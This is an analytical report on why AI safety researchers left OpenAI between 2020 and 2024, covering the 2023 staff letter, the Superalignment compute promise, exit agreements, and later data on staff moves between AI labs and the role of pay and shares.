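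Christiano told TIME that he left OpenAI mainly to return to theoretical research. He had done experimental work there largely because the field needed someone to start it. The departures to Anthropic influenced his timing, since many of his collaborators had gone and he had less reason to stay close to OpenAI. He had also thought a little about policy, because he expected that labs would need outside pressure and that people who weren't seen as "lab partisans" would help.

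Christiano has said he would probably have left OpenAI sooner if he hadn't had to manage the alignment team after another colleague's exit, and he still thought it valuable for labs to have strong alignment teams. But a journalist could easily have concluded that he quit over OpenAI's direction, because he was a leading safety researcher who left in the same months as Anthropic's founders, less than two years after the Microsoft deal. ARC later tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

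Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI to lead its alignment work at about the time that Christiano and the Anthropic founders left OpenAI. A count of safety researchers who changed frontier labs that winter would include his move into the lab whose mission had supposedly weakened.

### The November 2023 staff letter

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would replace him temporarily. The board said publicly only that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had voted to remove him.

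The following Monday, staff wrote in an open letter that they might leave and join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised to hire them, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people signed at first, and the total passed 700 that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee, but there is little doubt that the great majority of staff signed.

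Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, was the best-known safety researcher to sign the letter, and his signature makes it hard to see the letter as a vote against safety. PYMNTS reports that he signed on the Monday and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Press reports mostly named executives and didn't sort the other signatures by team. But only 23 employees didn't sign, so at most 23 safety researchers didn't. If OpenAI hypothetically had 60 safety researchers, at least 37 of them, or 62%, would have signed.

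### Why staff signed

Many of the signatories were probably loyal to Altman and to each other. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that there would be no company left to govern unless Altman and Brockman returned. Brockman had lost his board seat and quit when the board removed Altman. Staff also had little reason to trust the directors, who had fired a successful chief executive without giving details and then replaced Murati within days.

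Signatories may also have feared for the mission. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them describing the board's resignation as the step that would best serve OpenAI's mission, staff and investors. They also alleged that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A director could defend that view, since the non-profit existed to benefit humanity and had no duty to preserve a business. But an employee who believed OpenAI was the best hope for safe AGI would have found it alarming.

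Sutskever's behaviour fits this second explanation. He had told a fellow board member that he didn't think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI. But he later testified that he had thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Murati had also said she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and she signed too. Both knew far more than most staff about the case against Altman, and they still preferred his return to the company's collapse.

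Colleagues also called and messaged people who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. As the total rose, refusing would have become more conspicuous and less likely to change anything. An employee with doubts could sign to avoid trouble at work, so the last 200 signatures are weaker evidence of what the signers believed than the first 500.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive was about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. After he did, OpenAI gave staff an extra month to opt into the sale, according to a headline in a reading list by the writer Gwern.

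The share sale gave employees a strong reason to sign, but a weaker one to carry out the threat, because a mass move to Microsoft could have left them with shares in a company with almost no staff. They also committed themselves to very little, writing only that they "may choose to resign", according to B99.9 FM's *600 employees of OpenAI protest ouster of ex-CEO Sam Altman*. Money could explain why so many signed, but so could loyalty or fear for the company, and the letter alone isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

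### Following a leader or a mission

Altman returned less than five days after the board fired him, so his staff never had to decide whether to follow him. In Hirschman's terms, the letter was voice backed by a threat of exit, which was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The letter therefore can't show that the 97% of staff who signed it would have left with Altman, and it certainly can't show how many would leave over a broken safety commitment.

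Most signatories did not knowingly choose Altman over safety. Sutskever's private memos accused Altman of deceiving the board about safety protocols, but the directors kept the memos secret, so an employee who read only the public announcement could not have known that safety was part of the dispute. If the board had published its evidence, more safety researchers might have refused to sign.

The staff's choice of Microsoft is also weaker evidence about their commitment to safety than it looks. A researcher who cared only about safety might have preferred Anthropic, which already existed as a safety-focused rival. But Amodei later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic had about 300 staff at the start of 2024, so it couldn't have offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's directors approached Amodei about merging the two companies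 and replacing Altman, though the idea didn't get far.

In both the 2020 split and the 2023 letter, a group of colleagues rallied around a leader they trusted, though the outcomes were opposite. Anthropic's founders believed that following Amodei served the safety mission, and many OpenAI staff could sincerely have believed the same about bringing back Altman. Christiano, by contrast, didn't follow his collaborators to Anthropic. Sutskever supported Altman's return but left OpenAI in May 2024, the month the company closed the Superalignment team.

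## 2024: where OpenAI's safety researchers went

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed to dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a lab needs to train and run models.) Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

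### The 20% promise

The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total whenever OpenAI bought more chips. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and 1,000 by 2027 (invented numbers), the promised 20% would be 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

OpenAI also didn't say when the compute would arrive. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. But all of Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. It received far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. A source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team published an experiment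 in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Five sources told Kahn that the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI then, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the problem went back to the team's first days. OpenAI's safety mission weakened over the winter if the five are right, but if the other source is right, it had always been weaker than advertised and the researchers took a few months to find out. Either situation could make someone resign, but only the first fits the claim that researchers leave when a mission weakens.

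Staff had other reasons for doubt. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI gave staff nine days to safety-test GPT-4o, a major new model, before its launch in May 2024.

OpenAI didn't reply to Kahn's questions about the compute. Five US senators then asked the company whether it would honour the promise, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that it would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman added in a post, which NDTV reproduced, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

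Altman's reading is partly fair. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it hadn't promised the full 20% of compute to the Superalignment team alone. But it had promised that compute for controlling superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate. If that work now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI has loosened its commitment, even though it says it is keeping it.

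The four years run until July 2027, so nobody could have proved in 2024 that OpenAI had broken the literal promise. But the researchers already knew they weren't getting the chips they had planned their work around.

### Two resignations and a closure

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned" (Hetzner 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). That Friday, he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

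After both leaders had resigned, OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The closure therefore can't explain why Leike or Sutskever left, though it may explain some of the later departures. That October, Miles Brundage resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI disbanded that team as he left and moved its staff to other parts of the company. Each team may have been closed because its leadership left.

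After Leike had spent months struggling to get resources, the departure of his ally Sutskever that week finally led him to leave, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

OpenAI said the closure was a way to integrate the group more deeply into its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling later ones. By the end of the month, Altman was leading a new safety committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presents it as a replacement for the team he had just dismantled.

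Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the reorganisation could work, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more influence over it than a separate group does, but they also report to a manager who has other priorities.

The Decoder considered a less flattering explanation for the researchers' exit, in which OpenAI's managers stopped expecting very powerful AI soon and cut the team's resources, leaving its members feeling misunderstood. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought groups like this one talk themselves into extreme beliefs until their employer sidelines them. But The Decoder pointed out that Schulman, who was taking over Leike's job, also expected AGI within a few years, which is a problem for the theory.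 Even if LeCun was right about the researchers' beliefs, they would still have left because OpenAI didn't share their view of the danger, which is a mission-driven reason.

### Sutskever's new company

Sutskever didn't criticise OpenAI when he left. He wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ..." and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI. The founders said they would work on nothing else until they had built safe superintelligence, the company's first product, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

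Sutskever's farewell expressed confidence in OpenAI, but someone fully confident in it would have had little need to found Safe Superintelligence, a company with much the same goal. The new company's design addresses almost every point of Leike's complaint about products, so Sutskever may have shared it. He may also have wanted to run his own lab after six months without a role at OpenAI. Investors had put $1 billion into the company by that September, so founding it wasn't a financial sacrifice.

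Safe Superintelligence competed with OpenAI for researchers but had no customers, so it was at most a partial rival. Anthropic sells Claude, so a researcher who thinks that selling products corrupts safety work would face the same commercial pressure there as at OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence was a more logical choice for that researcher.

### Leike and Schulman at Anthropic

Leike announced on 28 May that he had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". He had left OpenAI less than two weeks earlier, as Quartz noted. His new team would work on three topics:

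- scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to judge unaided
- weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject of the December 2023 experiment
- automated alignment research, or getting AI systems to do the research themselves

All three had been part of OpenAI's plan in July 2023. Leike changed employers and kept his research programme.

Jan Leike's move is the clearest single case of a mission-driven researcher going to a rival. He publicly gave a safety reason for leaving, even though OpenAI could still have made trouble for him, and went to do the same work at a competitor with a better reputation for safety. His complaint was partly about computing power, so he may also have moved for resources, but I doubt he saw the two as separate, because a lab shows how much it values alignment research largely by how much compute it gives it. OpenAI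 staff continued to join Anthropic's team, including, later, Andrea Vallone.

Schulman's move looks like Leike's from the outside. OpenAI made him scientific lead for alignment after Leike resigned, and in August, less than three months into the job, he also left for Anthropic. A count of moves would show two consecutive heads of alignment going from OpenAI to the same rival in one summer.

John Schulman said he left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on AI safety, get a fresh perspective and work with people deeply engaged in the topics he cared about most, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. He said a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's executives were committed to investing in that research.

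Schulman had plenty of reasons to be polite about OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He had worked there for nearly nine years, and it was the only company he had ever worked for. But his denial that he left over its support for alignment deserves some weight, because he could have been polite without mentioning the subject. He was drawn to a research topic and the people working on it. That makes his move mission-driven in a sense, but he could have made it even if OpenAI's mission had not weakened.

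By February 2025, about six months after joining Anthropic, Schulman had left for Thinking Machines Lab, the company Murati founded after she quit OpenAI in September 2024. Thinking Machines had no stronger reputation for safety than Anthropic. Murati had been his colleague for years, and by Kahn's account she was one of the executives who decided to refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips. A researcher who wanted to build something new with people he knew would be more likely to make that move than one following the strongest safety mission.

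### Kokotajlo's estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders. That August he gave Fortune the only estimate of how many of OpenAI's safety staff had left. He said about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*), so about 14 people, or 47% of the group, had left within months. He didn't think they had coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

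OpenAI didn't comment at first. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI didn't dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer its own in that statement.

The estimate comes from Kokotajlo, a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he must have got some of it from friends who were still there. It covers only the people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, not the staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. By October, Fortune was reporting that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a term that seems to cover many more people than the 30 Kokotajlo had in mind.

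Losing 47% of a group in well under a year would be a lot for any employer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its other researchers left over the same months. OpenAI also struggled in 2024 to keep people who weren't known for safety work, such as Murati. If, for example, a fifth of all its researchers left in that period, safety staff were leaving at more than twice the overall rate.

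The estimate also means that just over half of the AGI safety staff were still at OpenAI in August, three months after the company closed the Superalignment team. Some of them had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, which is a good reason to stay.

### Who left, and where they went

The table lists 17 safety staff who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and two whom OpenAI dismissed. Goldman names twelve of them but doesn't give their next employers. The names of Kirchner, Burns and Uesato appear on later Anthropic research. Markov was working at Anthropic by 2025, when he and other former OpenAI staff filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring. "Not established" means there's no firm public evidence of where the person went next.

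| Name | Role at OpenAI | Left | Reason given | Next employer or project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Safety researcher | Early 2024 | Lost trust that OpenAI would develop AI responsibly | Not established |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders | AI Futures Project, a non-profit |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Safety and policy researcher | By May 2024 | None reported | Institute for Law & AI, a non-profit |
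| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-lead of Superalignment | May 2024 | A personal project | Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-lead of Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Anthropic |
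| Jonathan Uesato | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Anthropic |
| Todor Markov | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Not established |
| Steven Bills | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Not established |
| Yuri Burda | AGI safety researcher | By August 2024 | None reported | Not established |
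| John Schulman | Co-founder, head of alignment | August 2024 | To focus on alignment; denied a lack of support | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | More freedom to publish and more independence | Independent policy research |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November 2024 | Harder to trust that his work there would do good | Independent research |
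| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | November 2024 | Wanted to try something new | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher | November 2024 | None at the time | Independent research and writing |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April 2024 | Dismissed over an alleged leak | Founded an investment firm |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researcher | April 2024 | Dismissed over an alleged leak | Not established |

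Of the 17 who resigned, six went to Anthropic, five went to non-profits or independent work, and two went to new companies. The destinations of the other four are unknown, so Anthropic's share is between 35% (6 of 17) and 59% (10 of 17). Anthropic is the only rival lab that anyone in the table is known to have joined directly; nobody is known to have gone straight to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Weng returned to OpenAI in 2026.

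The dismissals don't belong in the count, because neither man chose to leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* lists them separately from the resignations, but some round-ups list everyone together as an exodus. Aschenbrenner's case is still relevant because, if his account is right, it showed his colleagues that they could be fired for objecting internally. He later said that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that a memo he sent to the board about OpenAI's weak security had contributed to his dismissal.

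Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Ngo publicly tied their resignations to a loss of trust in OpenAI or its priorities. Only Leike is known to have joined a rival, while Kokotajlo and Ngo went outside the labs, so these departures don't fit the claim about rivals well. Brundage, whose criticism of OpenAI was milder, said that neither it nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. On that view, moving to Anthropic wouldn't have solved his problem, and he chose to work on policy independently.

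Most of the people who went to Anthropic said little about why. Concern about safety is a plausible reason for Kirchner, Burns, Uesato and Markov, since they were safety researchers who left during OpenAI's most public safety dispute. Markov also sharply criticized Altman in the 2025 court brief. But Kirchner and Burns had written the December 2023 paper with Leike, a respected former manager who was hiring for the same research, so they may have moved because of concern about safety, a strong wish to work with him again, or both.

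Kokotajlo's estimate gives a rough sense of what share of OpenAI's AGI safety staff moved to Anthropic. The six people known to have gone there and the four whose destinations are unknown had all left OpenAI by August. If all ten were among the 30 staff in his estimate, between 20% and 33% moved to Anthropic, depending on where those four went. That is a remarkable share of a research group to move to a single competitor, but staying at OpenAI was still the most common response, at about 53%.

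These percentages are rough, because the table isn't a random sample. Journalists name people who are senior, who post about leaving, or who know a source. Kokotajlo was the main source for Goldman's article, so it probably favours people he knew and considered part of the exodus. Junior staff who left quietly are missing, and so is everyone who stayed. The destinations are biased too, because Anthropic publishes a lot of research under its staff's names, which makes a move there easier to trace than a move to a small company or a year off.

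### The agreements that kept leavers quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms. According to Kahn, departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they refused to sign, broke the agreement or even acknowledged that it existed. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, complained in a letter to Altman that the restriction lasted for life.

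Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was already changing its exit paperwork. In its reply to the five senators, OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

The senators had also asked about critics being excluded from share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could usually sell their shares only when it arranged a sale, and it could in principle leave out former employees who criticized it, leaving them with shares they couldn't turn into money. OpenAI answered only that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, so a cautious person might have stayed quiet even after Altman's apology.

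These agreements distort the table's "reason given" column. They discouraged people from making safety complaints, so the record probably undercounts principled resignations. Sutskever's warm farewell is nearly worthless as evidence because he wrote it before Vox exposed the terms. The people who did speak had to be willing to risk a great deal of money, so they were probably the most committed of those who left, and their choices may not be typical of researchers with milder doubts.

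Schulman's statement is more informative than Sutskever's because he made it days after OpenAI's pledge to the senators. But as a co-founder, he is the sort of person who might have had a mutual agreement, which would still have limited what he could say. The agreements explain much less about where people went, since they restricted what leavers could say about OpenAI. A researcher could sign one, keep the shares and start at Anthropic the next week.

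Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Judged by what people were willing to give up, he has the best claim of anyone in the table to be mission-driven, and he went to a non-profit.

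## 2025 and 2026: counts of moves between labs, and the part money plays

The list of safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 includes no other engineers to compare them with. Two firms have since counted moves across whole labs, and their counts are the closest available comparison.

### SignalFire's counts from LinkedIn

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Moves between DeepMind and Anthropic favoured Anthropic by nearly 11 to 1. The firm also compared the share of employees still at each company two years after joining, which was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

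The retention figures come from public LinkedIn profiles. The firm acknowledged that jobs and dates can be wrong or missing because people write their own profiles. It left out xAI, which was too new, and Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI group has no separate LinkedIn page. The firm also expected some of the movement from DeepMind to Anthropic, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff.

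The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind means very little. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) says the 80% refers to people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, puts Anthropic's staff at 85 at the start of 2023, so the group was probably about 100 people, and two points would be about two people. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is more likely to be real. But Anthropic's figure covers people who joined when the company was tiny, and they may not resemble the thousands who joined later.

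SignalFire credited Anthropic's lead to researcher autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among developers, and did not list safety. But Heather Doshay, a partner at the firm, later called Anthropic's mission and culture a huge draw for job seekers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. These are informed guesses about motive, because a LinkedIn profile shows where someone went but not why.

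### Correcting for the size of the labs

"Eight times more likely" probably compares the number of people who moved in each direction, not each engineer's chances of moving. *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, 王's Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, describes the DeepMind ratio as 11 people moving to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. Such counts depend on how many people each lab employs.

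In a made-up example, OpenAI has 3,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000. If 80 engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 move the other way, the flow ratio is 8 to 1. But the 80 are 2.7% of OpenAI's engineers and the 10 are 1% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI is only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. Dividing the flow ratio by the ratio of the labs' sizes corrects for the difference in size.

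Three to one is a reasonable guess for the relative sizes of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pasricha gives total staff of 770 at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, apparently in late 2023. That is 2.6 to 1, which would make the per-person ratio of moves about 3.1 to 1. Correcting for size affects the DeepMind ratio more, because DeepMind was much bigger. If it had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, the ratio would fall from 11 to 1 to 2.2 to 1, and if it had eleven times as many, the difference would disappear.

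It's also possible to overcorrect for lab size. A bigger lab has more people who could leave, but it usually has more vacancies too, which should attract people. By Pasricha's figures, OpenAI added about 395 people in 2023 and Anthropic about 215. If engineers had simply gone where the jobs were, more of them should have gone to OpenAI, so they probably did prefer Anthropic in this period, for whatever reason.

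### Zeki Data's ratios

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, produced a larger and more recent count, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki compiled its analysis from public information in August 2026. It covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies and leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff.

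The main measure is the ratio of arrivals to departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

A lab can get a high ratio of arrivals to departures by keeping its staff or by hiring many people. To separate the two, let *d* be annual departures as a share of the staff at the start of the year, and let *r* be the ratio. Arrivals are then *rd*, and the lab grows by *g* = *rd* − *d*, so *d* = *g*/(*r* − 1).

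Zeki puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Anthropic makes 22 hires per departure, a net gain of 21 people, so its yearly departure rate is 1.52/21, or about 7%. OpenAI makes 5.7 hires per departure, a net gain of 4.7, so its rate is 0.97/4.7, or about 21%. OpenAI's departure rate is therefore nearly three times Anthropic's, although Anthropic's hires per departure are almost four times OpenAI's.

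However, the growth figures are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. For DeepMind, with its average growth of 27%, the formula gives a departure rate of 27% using the 2026 ratio and about 2% using the 2023 ratio, so it's useless for DeepMind unless the growth figure and the ratio cover the same period.

The estimate for Anthropic holds up better. Its total workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That growth rate, about 169% a year, would put the departure rate at 8% instead of 7%. The estimates for both labs also roughly agree with the LinkedIn data. If 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's left each year, 86% of Anthropic's and 63% of OpenAI's would remain after two years. SignalFire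 found 80% and 67%.

A different set of ratios agrees much less well. In August 2025, Mint reported new SignalFire research on how much faster companies were hiring engineers than losing them. The table compares the figures.

| Lab | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (Mint) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 | 152% |
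| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 | Not reported |
| DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 | 27% |

Anthropic's ratio is 2.68 in one column and 22 in another. Some of the gap could come from different definitions, since SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) counts software, infrastructure and data engineers, whereas Zeki's group includes research scientists. But the lower ratio is hard to believe alongside Zeki's growth rate, because together they imply that Anthropic loses the equivalent of 90% of its starting staff each year. Both columns rank the labs in the same order, so Anthropic's lead is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the source.

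### Safety researchers in the totals

Neither firm separated safety researchers from other staff, which would be difficult to do from public profiles. Zeki's group includes people with the title "member of technical staff", which AI labs give to many kinds of employees. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, mentions seven former chief technology officers who joined Anthropic under that title.

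Safety researchers are also too few to affect the totals noticeably. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 4,360 between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If all of the roughly 30 AGI safety staff in Kokotajlo's estimate had moved to Anthropic in that period, they would have made up 0.7% of the increase. So safety researchers could be moving for different reasons from everyone else without this showing up in either study.

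The counts are still useful as a baseline. At least six safety researchers went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Suppose that none went the other way, and that each move between the two labs had the same 8 in 9 chance of being towards Anthropic as an ordinary engineer's. All six would then go to Anthropic with probability (8/9)⁶, or about 49%. In other words, the one-way traffic among safety researchers is roughly what we'd expect if they were moving like other engineers. (The calculation treats the six as making separate decisions, which is doubtful for people who had worked together.)

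The direction of the moves therefore adds little to what Jan Leike and others said, though Leike may still have been right about his own reasons for leaving.

AI workers also often moved in large numbers to a new favourite company before the safety disputes at OpenAI. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues mapped moves between companies from 2010 to 2022 using about 535 million employment records. By 2022, the top tenth of companies received 73% of the AI workers who moved, up from 56% in 2010. In the United States, about 27% of the most central companies in the AI network dropped out of the leading group each year, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers. Anthropic's rise could be another such change in the leading group, although the study has no data on why anyone moved.

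### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to staff a new "superintelligence" lab by hiring from its competitors, reportedly with signing bonuses of $100 million. At least seven people at OpenAI accepted offers, according to Fortune (2025). Mint names two people who left Anthropic for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, both of whom had worked at Meta for years before.

Dario Amodei said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In his view, Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely alignment with the mission. He also refused to match Meta's offers. Jackson quotes him explaining that an engineer shouldn't earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick them.

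The gap between OpenAI's seven departures and Anthropic's two narrows after adjusting for the size of each lab. If OpenAI had three times as many eligible staff, it lost them at only about 1.2 times Anthropic's rate. Both counts are minimums, and they are so small that one more departure from Anthropic would make its rate higher than OpenAI's. Calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of offers Meta made at each lab, which isn't public.

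Altman also credited OpenAI's mission. During Meta's recruiting drive, he wrote in a memo to researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", Parekh recalls in *AI*. So a researcher could turn down Meta out of devotion to OpenAI's goal of building AGI, with safety playing little part in the decision.

Still, anyone who turned down $100 million gave up more than almost any other researcher in this debate, which is good evidence that they valued something besides immediate pay. It might have been the mission, their colleagues, or shares they expected to become more valuable. But they still trusted their lab when they refused, so the refusal doesn't show where they would go if they lost that trust.

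Neither money nor a strong safety mission always kept people at a lab. Meta attracted prized recruits with money, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several soon left, some for OpenAI. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

OpenAI offered retention bonuses above $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more to keep people from joining Sutskever, according to a Reuters report cited in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Some researchers who had doubts about OpenAI may have stayed because of these offers.

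Money also seems to have brought people back to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines, who said the January 2026 departures for OpenAI had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher was speaking about other people's motives, but had no obvious reason to invent this one. Kahn and Goldman also point to the prospect of a much earlier stock-market listing at OpenAI.

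### Shares before a stock-market listing

A researcher who joins a company before it goes public can make far more from shares than from salary. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at that price, and that an estimated 598 employees other than the founders each held over $100 million.

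The $40 million average is a poor guide to what a typical recruit gained, because early employees hold much of the stock and the 598 were only about 11% of the staff. But even late arrivals did well. Shares worth $1 million in April 2026, when Anthropic bought back shares at $25.91 each, were worth about $3.2 million at the listing seven months later.

The listing was still years away in 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain moves to Anthropic in those years, but the possibility that Anthropic's shares would rise might. 王 cites Zuhayeer Musa, a co-founder of the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, who thought people saw more room for growth in those shares. In mid-2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. Google was already a public company, and one researcher's work was unlikely to move its share price much. Shares are therefore probably a better explanation for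 people leaving DeepMind than for people leaving OpenAI, who already had fast-growing shares.

Shares also give people a reason to stay. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to $2 million of stock from each person with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. SignalFire also measured retention at two years. The people counted in its 80% figure had already reached two years by early 2025, so the offer probably didn't keep many of them from leaving before then, but a similar rule could raise the retention rate of later recruits even if their feelings about the mission don't change.

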